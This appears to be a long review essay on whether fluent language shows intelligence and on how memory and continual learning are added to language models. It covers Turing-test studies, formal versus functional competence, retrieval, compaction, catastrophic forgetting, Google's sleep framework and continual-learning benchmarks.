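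People are easier to fool when they can't ask questions. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a large study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, in which people read finished conversations. They took conversations between two people for human 64% of the time and conversations between two chatbots 57% of the time. For BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, the figure was 67%. When judges could question GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were right in all ten conversations, partly because it refused some questions in a characteristic way. They were no longer always right when the test was repeated with a version of Llama 3 without such restrictions. Simple software classifiers beat the human judges at most of the study's tasks, so text that people can't tell apart may still contain differences that a program can find.

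Spoken conversation remains harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test of systems that listen and talk, in which human judges classified the dialogues correctly 73% of the time.

### Formal and functional competence

"Command of language" can mean two things, which *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) calls formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is", even though "cabinet" comes right before the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done. It requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, the ability to follow a changing situation and some understanding of other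 people, none of which is specific to language.

A model can recognize a sentence's grammatical form without fully understanding its meaning. Some models recognized the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax has improved, the semantics must have improved too.

Language models gained formal competence early. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, usually wrote grammatical English. When asked to continue a sentence about the meaning of life, it wrote, "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The sentence is grammatical, but its meaning is unclear. Models can also gain formal competence from much less text than the largest models use. In a 2023 competition, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the age of ten. The best model scored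 86% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people.

Functional competence took longer. In the last revision of their paper, from April 2024, Mahowald and colleagues considered models' English grammar close to human level but their reasoning and knowledge patchy. They also observed that developers had begun training models for particular skills instead of relying only on more text and larger models. A year later, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle noted in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that this training had markedly improved reasoning, though they still saw a clear gap between formal and functional competence. The gap has probably narrowed a great deal since then, judging by the proposed Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's internal model.

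This history supports the distinction between grammar and reasoning. If they were a single ability, GPT-2's good grammar should have come with good reasoning. Instead, developers needed years of further work and a different kind of training to get models to reason well.

### From fluent language to thought

People who take fluency as a sign of general intelligence seem to rely on a short argument:

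1. The system produces fluent language.
2. Anything that produces fluent language can think.
3. So the system can think.

Mahowald and colleagues regard this as a fallacy. They explain its appeal by noting that, until recently, only people spoke fluently, and that people ordinarily infer what others know and want from what they say.

Evidence from the brain shows that language and thought can work separately. Global aphasia, usually the result of a stroke, leaves people with a handful of words and little ability to understand others. Some of these patients can still play chess and do mathematics, as Musser mentioned, and can also reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. In brain scans of healthy people, a set of areas known as the language network, usually in the left half of the brain, becomes active when they read, hear or produce sentences. It does not respond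 when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. Logic and arithmetic engage a different network, and patients with more damage to it do worse on tests of reasoning. In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, one of Mahowald's co-authors, argued with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson that people use language mainly to communicate rather than to think.

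Hanna and colleagues cite critics who say this research leans too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that formal and functional language can be separated at all. The patients provide stronger evidence than the scans because they show directly what someone can do with almost no language. But adults who have had strokes usually spoke for decades beforehand, so their cases show only that a mature mind can keep thinking after it loses language. They leave open whether that mind could have developed without language.

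The second premise is that fluency is sufficient for thought, and cases of thought without language cannot refute that. GPT-2 comes close to a counterexample if "fluent" means grammatical. If "fluent" instead means able to talk sensibly about any subject for as long as the judge likes, the second premise is much more plausible, because talking that way already requires knowledge and reasoning. But then the first premise needs far more support than eight messages of small talk. The argument looks sound only if "fluent" means grammatical in the first premise and sensible about everything in the second.

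Agüera y Arcas defends language as a sufficient sign by arguing that language models, unlike brains, do not cleanly separate language from general ability. Hanna and colleagues tested a similar claim by looking for circuits, small parts of a model that can do a given task on their own. For example, they can run a model on "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", and on "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". They then replace parts of the model's internal activity in the first run with activity from the second. If the model still outputs "are", the replaced parts were not needed, and the rest is the circuit. A circuit usually makes up no more than 5% of the model.

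They did this for five formal and five functional tasks in five models. Circuits for grammar overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and knowledge, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no counterpart to the brain's single language network. A second measure showed more separation. Circuits for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for one functional task did better on other functional tasks than on formal ones. This is limited evidence against Agüera y Arcas. It suggests that training can begin to separate the two abilities without anyone designing it to, but the tasks were small, and a circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" may reveal little about how a model holds a conversation.

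### The octopus, the parrot and the limits of text

Some sceptics argue that a system trained only on text could never understand it, however well it writes. *Large Language Models* (2023) compares Mahowald's distinction with one that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller drew in 2020, between the form of language and the meaning outside it. In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

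The following year Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its slogan by calling language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning.

The octopus example combines two claims. The first is that the octopus would fail, which depends on how little it has read. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes countless descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, and a current chatbot can give reasonable advice. The second claim is that even a good answer would not show understanding, because the octopus still has no link between the words and the things they refer to. No conversation could refute this, since it applies to every possible answer. If AGI means being able to do what people can do, the second claim matters only if the missing link causes failures somewhere.

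Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the parrot objection as the claim that models only recombine patterns from their training data and therefore must fail on truly new problems. She reports that four of the university's academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already exists. They cite the best models' gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, whose organizers set new problems every year. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof would be a more striking example, because nobody had published a solution to copy. Such results are hard to explain if models merely repeat what they have read.

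Even GPT-2 did more than repeat its training text. Mahowald and colleagues cite research showing that most of the sequences of five or more words it produced did not appear there. Other models were sensitive to constructions like "Surprising though I know it may be", which occurred only 58 times in a collection of 7 billion sentences.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So predicting text can produce an internal model of what the text is about, at least when that is as simple as a game board. It is much less clear how accurate such internal models are for people, objects and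 events.

Current systems also fit the octopus story less well, because many of them learn from more than text. A model that writes a program during reinforcement learning is scored on whether the program works. This score gives the model a narrow link to something outside language, and the octopus had no such link.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different objection, which is that language models are the wrong kind of system. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He wants systems that learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it. His design, JEPA, compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, rather than predicting the next word or pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter.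 A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

Driving illustrates the appeal of LeCun's view. The article's author learned to drive after about 50 hours of practice, while a language model that has read every driving manual can't drive. But Waymo's self-driving system learns from experience, and it has needed more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Evidently, learning from the world instead of text isn't enough to make a machine learn as quickly as a person. The example also matters less if AGI covers only non-physical tasks, as in Google DeepMind's levels. LeCun may still be right that language models will stall. But Transformer finds little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving soon, and his alternative hasn't yet shown comparable breadth.

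Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to treat a language model's text as proof of thought, because engineers build these models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. In his view, passing the bar exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. This objection is a serious problem for the Turing test, which judges only whether text seems human, but a much smaller one for tasks with an independent check. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same reasoning seems to apply to mathematical proofs, which other people or a computer can verify however humanlike the wording.

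### Why fluency now carries less weight

Fluency was strong evidence of intelligence as long as nothing unintelligent was fluent. Turing could reasonably assume this in 1950, since no machine could hold a conversation and he had no reason to think grammar would be much easier than reasoning. Since GPT-2, fluent systems have ranged from small models with hardly any reasoning ability to ones that can do advanced mathematics, and it is hard to tell them apart by the quality of their prose. A system that couldn't handle language would still be a poor candidate for AGI under most definitions, so testing for fluency remains useful for ruling systems out.

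The Turing test also no longer measures quite what Turing intended. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic and chess for so long that judges no longer treat these as human strengths, and a machine must hide much of what it knows to pass. Jones and Bergen expect the results to keep changing as people's ideas about machines change. A model that passes now could fail next year, with no change in its abilities, if judges get better at spotting AI.

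Even people who think AGI has arrived no longer base their argument on conversation. According to Johnson, the four academics who claimed in *Nature* that it has arrived sort the evidence into three tiers and put the Turing test in the lowest, alongside basic literacy.

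## How memory is added to language models

A language model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. A chatbot can refer to something a user wrote twenty messages earlier because the harness, the software that runs the model, sends it the whole conversation again each time the user writes. If the harness left out the first ten messages, the model's reply could not draw on them. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this lack of memory between replies statelessness, and note that it stops agents from learning from earlier interactions.

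While a language model works through a text, it temporarily stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier tokens again for every new one. The cache covers only the text in the context window. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as short-term memory.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new ones. A model has only what it learned in training and what is currently in its context window. Developers add memory either by storing information outside the model and putting it back into the context window when it seems useful, or by letting the weights change during use.

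### Human memory and its machine counterparts

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of human memory, and designers of AI systems have borrowed the names.

| Human memory | Example | Nearest machine counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Holding a phone number in mind while dialling | The context window | People hold a few items at once, while a context window can hold whole books word for word |
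| Episodic | Remembering last year's birthday dinner | Logs of past conversations | A log stays the same each time a model reads it, while people partly reconstruct the past |
| Semantic | Knowing that Canberra is Australia's capital | Facts in the weights or in stored notes | The weights and the notes can contradict each other, and nothing automatically reconciles them |
| Procedural | Riding a bicycle | Trained behaviour, or saved instructions and scripts | A model has to read saved instructions every time, so they are closer to a recipe than a habit |

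*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms only as vocabulary and warns that they are not evidence that machine memory works like human memory. It still describes the distinctions as useful, because many failures come from storing events, facts and temporary plans together. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's short-term and long-term memory need not be separate components. The same text file can serve as either, depending on when the agent reads and writes it.

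### Memory outside the weights

Hu and colleagues describe an agent's memory with three operations, which in slightly condensed notation are

$$M_{t+1} = E\big(F(M_t, \varphi_t)\big), \qquad m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)$$

Here $M_t$ is everything in the store at step $t$, and $\varphi_t$ is what the latest step produced, such as a message or the result of a search. Formation, $F$, selects what to keep. Evolution, $E$, merges duplicates in the store, resolves contradictions and discards what is no longer useful. Retrieval, $R$, takes the agent's current observation $o_t$ and its task $Q$ and returns the relevant part of the store, $m_t$, which goes into the context window.

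A longer context window avoids all three operations by keeping all the text in the model's input. This is simple but takes a lot of computation. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares each token with those before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimists' case that a longer context window could be enough. On this view, new employees often take six months to become productive, and a model with six months of work in its context window might not need to change its weights.

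An employee who reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would accumulate 6.25 million tokens over 125 working days. Processing them together takes nearly 4,000 times as many comparisons as processing a context of 100,000 tokens. Newer designs skip most of these comparisons, but video would fill the context window much faster than text. Han and colleagues also argue that capacity is only part of memory. A long window might contain both an old deadline and a new one, and the model would still have to work out which applies.

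Compaction replaces old context with a summary. When the context window is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to summarize the conversation so far, deletes the original text and continues with the summary and the latest messages. The model has to select details for the summary before it is clear which ones will matter later. Long tasks may need many rounds of compaction, and details can be lost in each round. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

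Retrieval keeps the old text in a separate store and fetches only the parts that seem relevant. First, the software cuts the text into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Next, it turns the user's new message into a vector $q$ in the same way and compares this with each stored vector $d$, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

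$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The harness then copies the highest-scoring passages into the context window. Many systems also search for exact keywords or favour recent passages. Engineers call the overall method retrieval-augmented generation. Luo and colleagues warn against letting the store grow without limit, because errors in it spread to later work and make agents perform worse.

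An agent can also write its own notes and reread them, as Claude Code does. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes research that Anthropic published on 6 November 2026, in which two Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red and could keep notes in a folder. Sonnet 3.7, the older model, recorded almost everything. After about 10,000 steps it had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges.

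Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to writing down only what the game didn't already show, such as strategies it had tried. But Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, and might have won more badges than the older model even with the older model's notes.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the notes better. Claude had wrongly recorded that a building stood on the east side of a mountain, so when it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. With this note, it fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then had the model compare the same notes with the exact log of the session, a process the company calls dreaming. The model found and fixed the error, and with the corrected note it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is only one error in one game, but it shows that a single false memory can ruin a long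 task and that raw logs are worth keeping as a check.

Agents can save skills as well as facts. After filling in the same expense form ten times, an agent might turn the ten logs into one page of instructions or a short program. Luo and colleagues describe this as a progression from storage, which keeps raw records, through reflection, which corrects them, to experience, which extracts rules from many records. The rules should be much shorter than the records, but they can go out of date without warning. A script written for an old version of the form might fail or, worse, put numbers in the wrong boxes.

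### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three versions since April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026). The first version kept a list of facts about the user, but ChatGPT added to it only during conversations and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI compares it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The saved facts also became outdated.

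In April 2025 OpenAI added dreaming to ChatGPT, a background process that uses past chats to write an up-to-date picture of the user. Dreaming wasn't good enough to replace the saved list, so it supplemented it. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on dreaming. It can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI has also cut the computation needed to offer dreaming to free users about fivefold, which suggests that cost was a serious obstacle.

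OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT remembers facts from earlier, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time, and says that the new version improves on all three. Because OpenAI is testing its own product, the results are better evidence of improvement between versions than of the latest version's reliability.

Claude used to combine a user's chats into a summary that it updated every 24 hours. In August 2026 it began saving topics during the conversation, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. Each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that paying users can also ask Claude to search their old conversations through retrieval.

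Claude leaves health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects out of its memory unless the user opts in, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status. If a user deletes a conversation, the memories from it remain until the user deletes them separately. The older system updated its summary when a user deleted a conversation. With the change, users can correct individual memories more easily, but they can also more easily leave behind information they meant to delete.

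### An allergy from March to June

Suppose a user asks for a birthday cake recipe in March and adds that peanuts give her a rash. In June she asks for a week of dinners and doesn't mention the allergy. The system has to write the fact down, store it, keep it up to date, retrieve it and use it.

The system could fail at the first step. The 2024 version of ChatGPT might well have missed a passing remark, while dreaming can pick one up from the chat history. Claude would not save the remark by default because it concerns her health. She could opt in, and Anthropic gives remembering a gluten allergy as an example of the benefits, but if she does so in May, Claude won't go back and save the remark from March. She could ask Claude to search her old chats, but if she remembers to do that, she could mention the peanuts herself.

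Storage could fail in several ways. If she has kept one conversation going since March, a long enough context window will still contain the remark, unless compaction has reduced the exchange to "the user wanted a cake recipe". Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, so a remark in a project about the party wouldn't carry over to an ordinary chat.

In April, tests show that almonds were the cause. The system now has to replace a fact it has already stored. If it only adds a new note, the store will contain both facts. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated facts tend to cause errors that go unnoticed, since they still look relevant to the question. Rewriting the notes can also introduce errors. A background process that merges "allergic to almonds" with "doesn't like walnuts" might produce "avoids nuts", which reads like a preference rather than an allergy.

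A simplified example with two-number vectors shows how retrieval can miss the user's allergy. The first number represents food and the second health. The June request for dinners is (1, 0), a note that the user likes curry is also (1, 0), and the note about her allergy is (0.6, 0.8). The curry note has a similarity of 1 to the request, and the allergy note only 0.6. If the harness fetches the five best matches and the store contains a dozen notes about favourite dishes, the model never receives the allergy note. Claude's older system avoided this by loading a full summary into every conversation, but such a summary has to stay short, so the system could have left out the allergy when writing it.

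Even with the allergy in its context window, the model might suggest a korma without accounting for the ground almonds cooks often use to thicken it. A saved meal-planning skill written in February might also keep producing the old menu.

If each of the five steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five succeed only 77% of the time. That might be acceptable for remembering a hotel preference, but it is dangerous for remembering an allergy.

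### Tests of recall

Most memory benchmarks test only part of this chain. In "needle in a haystack" tests, researchers hide a sentence in a very long text and ask the model for it. LoCoMo (2024) has questions about two-person conversations that span many sessions. These conversations average fewer than 20,000 tokens, so a current model can read one in full and answer without long-term memory. LongMemEval (2024) has 500 questions and much longer chat histories. It tests whether an assistant can find facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, notice updates and say when the history doesn't contain an answer.

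LongMemEval would detect a system that still named peanuts as the cause after April. But most questions in such tests ask for the stored information more or less directly, which makes it clear what to look for. The June request is harder because it doesn't mention allergies. A system could therefore score high on recall and still propose a dangerous menu. These tests show even less about whether a system gets better at its work over time.

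### Why new training erases old knowledge

Storing the allergy in the weights would avoid having to fetch it from a file. But a neural network trained only on new material often loses abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still occurs in large language models.

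Training a network on a new task can make it lose an old one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Engineers then train it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this answer, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 for the old input.

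Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer to both tasks, so this network had enough capacity for both. It forgot the old task because nothing in the new training penalized mistakes on it. Behrouz and colleagues instead attribute catastrophic forgetting to limited capacity. Capacity does become the limit as tasks accumulate, since two weights can't generally satisfy three unrelated requirements.

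The human brain seems to reduce the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus quickly stores new experiences in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. The hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep, which probably helps the neocortex absorb them.

IBM groups the older remedies for forgetting in artificial networks into three kinds: replay, limits on changes to important weights, and extra capacity for new skills. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations that the network generates, into the new training. In the two-weight network, training on both inputs together gives the correct weights of 3 and −1. But replay requires old data and more computation, and a company can't repeat all of pre-training every time a user mentions a new fact, such as an allergy.

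Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known method of the second kind. After a network learns task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to it. While the network learns task B, training then minimizes

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^{A}_i)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta^A_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ is the importance of that weight to the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. The more important a weight is, the more the total loss rises when the weight moves away from its old value.

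In the two-weight network, the method only finds a compromise. If the new task and the penalty count equally, the first weight settles at 2, halfway between its old value and the one the new task needs. The second weight stays at 1, because the new task doesn't use it and moving it incurs a penalty. The network then answers 3 instead of 2 on the old task and 2 instead of 3 on the new one. Moving both weights together would solve the problem, but the method doesn't find this solution because it treats each weight separately.

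### Weights that change during use

Test-time training lets a model continue to learn while it reads. After each stretch of text $x_t$, the system updates some of the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; x_t)$$

where $L$ is a loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Ordinary training uses the same rule. The difference is that the update happens while someone is using the model. Zhoubian and colleagues list drift, instability and a mismatch of objectives among its risks. The mismatch matters for the allergy, because a model can become better at predicting a conversation without retaining the one fact that the user will need in June.

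Google's Titans adds a memory module to the model and uses surprise to decide what to store. Text that the module predicts badly produces a large gradient, and so a large change in the module's weights. This avoids storing repeated text and takes little computation, but important information is not always surprising. For example, a remark about a nut allergy is hardly surprising in a conversation about baking, but it is important to remember.

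Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, goes further by giving different parts of the model different rates of change. Its prototype, Hope, builds on Titans and adds a chain of blocks called a continuum memory system. With ordinary gradient descent, the update for block $\ell$ at step $i$ is

$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C_\ell}^{i} \eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta^{(\ell)}_t; x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C_\ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

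The interval $C_\ell$ is the number of steps that block $\ell$ waits between updates. If one block has an interval of 1,000 and the next 10,000, the first updates ten times as often. Fast blocks can adapt to the current conversation, while slow blocks adapt to patterns that persist for much longer. A normal transformer is the extreme case, because its context changes constantly while its weights stay fixed after training.

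The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports that Google tested versions of Hope with up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. At that size, Hope scored about 58 on a set of benchmarks, compared with about 57 for Titans and 52 for a transformer. It also did better at finding information in long texts. The advantage over Titans is small, and these models are tiny by current standards. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thought Hope could reduce interference but had not solved forgetting.

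### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues argue that updating blocks at different speeds delays forgetting but does not prevent it, because new knowledge still competes for the same weights. They propose giving the model periods of "sleep", in which it takes in no new text and consolidates what it has learned. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented the idea to a wider audience in Google Research's *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026, though a version of the paper had been public since September 2025.

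Sleep begins when a fast block is due for an update that might erase recent knowledge. It first moves that knowledge to a slower block:

1. The system computes the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It switches on a small set of unused weights, called an expert, in the slower block.
3. It treats the model before the update as a teacher, and the model with the new fast weights and the extra expert as a student. It trains only the expert, until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's.
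4. It applies the update and clears any temporary experts in the fast block, so that the block can use that capacity again.

The student practises on text that it and the teacher generate, so this stage needs no outside data. Freezing the student's other weights protects older knowledge. The expert also adds few weights. If a layer is 4,000 numbers wide, a full matrix has 16 million weights, while an expert made of two thin matrices of width 16 has 128,000. But a model has a limited number of spare experts, and those in the slowest block have no slower block to pass their contents to.

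A second stage, which Google also calls dreaming, resembles practice. The model writes synthetic training examples from new material, sometimes using a randomly chosen expert to bring in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the examples that seem likely to change the weights most, along with a few random ones. It trains a separate copy of the model on each and rewards the model for writing examples that improve a copy's performance.

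Three companies use "dreaming" for different processes. Anthropic's version corrects an agent's notes, OpenAI's rewrites a profile of the user, and Google's changes the model's weights.

The table gives some of the results Behrouz and colleagues report. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data. OPSD and GRPO are other ways to train a model to reason.

| Test | Starting model | Best rival | Sleep |
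|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one passage, with the passage removed | 31.9% | 46.7% (SEAL) | 48.9% |
| The same after training on 200 passages | 31.9% | 43.2% (SEAL) | 46.2% |
| Mathematics competition AIME 2024, 8 billion parameters | 73.8% | 76.6% (OPSD) | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025, 8 billion parameters | 68.1% | 68.1% (GRPO) | 69.0% |
| ARC puzzles, 1 billion parameters | 0% | 72.5% (SEAL) | 80% |

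On the passages, the method improves greatly on the starting model but beats SEAL by only two or three percentage points. Most of the improvement over the starting model depends on dreaming. Without it, the score for a single passage falls from 48.9% to 35.7%. Even the full method answers fewer than half the questions correctly, whereas a model with the passage in its context window could look up most of the answers. The high ARC score is based on only eight puzzles, chosen after the researchers had removed those they considered unsolvable in standard set-ups, and the lead over SEAL is equivalent to about half a puzzle.

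The strongest evidence on forgetting comes from a test in which models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, neither of which was in their pre-training data. When an ordinary model received material on both languages in sequence, its performance dropped sharply. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than putting the material in the context window for at least one language. In another test, Hope found and combined facts almost perfectly in texts of up to 10 million tokens, but the larger models it was compared with, including GPT-4, were old and had no special training for the task.

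Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that the architecture is fixed and that people set the training rules, contrary to some readers' belief that Google had announced a model that could improve itself without supervision. Google also has not shown that the method works in a model close to the size of its best ones.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a different method, in which the model goes over its recent context several times and stores the results in fast-changing weights before clearing the cache. More passes improved its reasoning about text it could no longer see. The experiments tested models of modest size on synthetic tasks and a mathematics benchmark. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes that the results on synthetic data left unclear whether the method would help models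 trained on ordinary web text adapt to new tasks.

### Text files or weights

| Approach | Capacity | Cost | Correction | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | Limited by the window | Rises steeply with length | Easy to add a correction, but the old text remains | Old and new statements compete for attention |
| Compaction | High, with loss of detail | Low | Easy if someone notices the error | Details disappear for good |
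| Retrieval | Very large | Low for each request | Easy to edit or delete an entry | Irrelevant or outdated entries crowd out useful ones |
| Notes and skills | Large, but upkeep grows | Computation to write and revise | Easy for the user to read and edit | False notes mislead later work |
| Weights updated during use | Limited by the number of weights | Extra training during use | Hard to locate one fact | New learning can erase old |
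| Sleep framework | Grows until spare experts run out | Periods of training offline | Hard to locate one fact | Lower in small-scale tests |

Text outside the model is much easier to control. Han and colleagues judge that external memory is best for tracing where a memory came from and proving that it is gone, and that memory inside the network is worst. If the weights contained the mistaken peanut allergy, the user couldn't correct it on a settings page. Engineers would have to train the model again and hope that the correction didn't affect anything else. Companies would also have to keep separate weights for each user or risk mixing one person's allergy into another's advice.

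Goodhart raises the related problem that if a model's weights keep changing after release, the pre-release tests companies rely on to know how it will behave may no longer apply. Two users may also get models that behave differently.

Memory stored as text has to fit in the context window every time the model needs it, and some things are hard to write down. A few lines can record an allergy, but a language, or the judgment a person gains from years in a job, might take millions of tokens to convey, so they are better candidates for storage in the model's weights.

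## Whether memory lets a system learn from experience

An agent could have perfect recall and still be bad at learning. Suppose a bookkeeping agent can quote every invoice it has processed, but makes the same tax mistake on a supplier's hundredth invoice as on the first. It would get full marks on a test of recall, even though it has not learned to do its job better.

Continual learning means gaining lasting ability from experience after deployment without losing earlier ability. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a forum post, reports that many people see this as a key capability that language models lack, and lists what counts as continual learning among the questions that need more study. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, offer a definition broad enough to cover most answers:

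$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the model's weights after $n$ rounds of learning, and $s_n$ is whatever the harness has stored outside them, such as notes and saved skills. The new experience, $e_n$, includes the results of the agent's actions and any feedback. The procedure $U_n$ uses this experience to change the weights, the stored state or both. If the bookkeeping agent writes the correct tax rule in a file, only $s$ changes. If engineers train the model on the corrected invoices, $\theta$ changes. Both changes are meant to improve the agent's later work, so storing invoices without ever improving that work would not be enough.

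### Six jobs with something to learn

Measuring improvement requires a series of related tasks in which experience with the early ones should help with the later ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains such series in six domains. The tasks in each series share a hidden structure that models should not already know from training, and parts of the situation change as the series progresses. ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning, but only within one game at a time.

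| Domain | Length | What an agent can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 40 questions | Where the data is and how it is coded | New and renamed columns and tables after question 20 |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | The layout of the code and how to test it | A different codebase after nine bugs |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels transmitters use, even when silent | More channels become visible |
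| Disease forecasting | 20 reports | Which traits predict survival | Five studies with different variables and biases |
| Poker | 120 hands | How each opponent bets | The opponent, four times |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | How demand grows for each type of product | Which shop's sales are visible |

In the database task, the agent answers questions about products and reviews on Amazon. Column names are abbreviated, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores zero. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries on later questions.

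A high score alone could just mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice. In the stateful run it keeps its experience, and in the stateless run it meets every task as if it were the first. They define

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{stateful} - \text{stateless}}{\text{maximum} - \text{stateless}}$$

where the first two terms are average scores and the maximum is the best possible average. If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Experience has given it a quarter of the improvement that was still possible. A system that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 has a gain of 0.5, although its score rose by less, because it had less room to improve.

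The table shows the gains for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one kind of memory.

| Kind of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Coding agent with compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% | Not tested |
| Notes that the model writes itself | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
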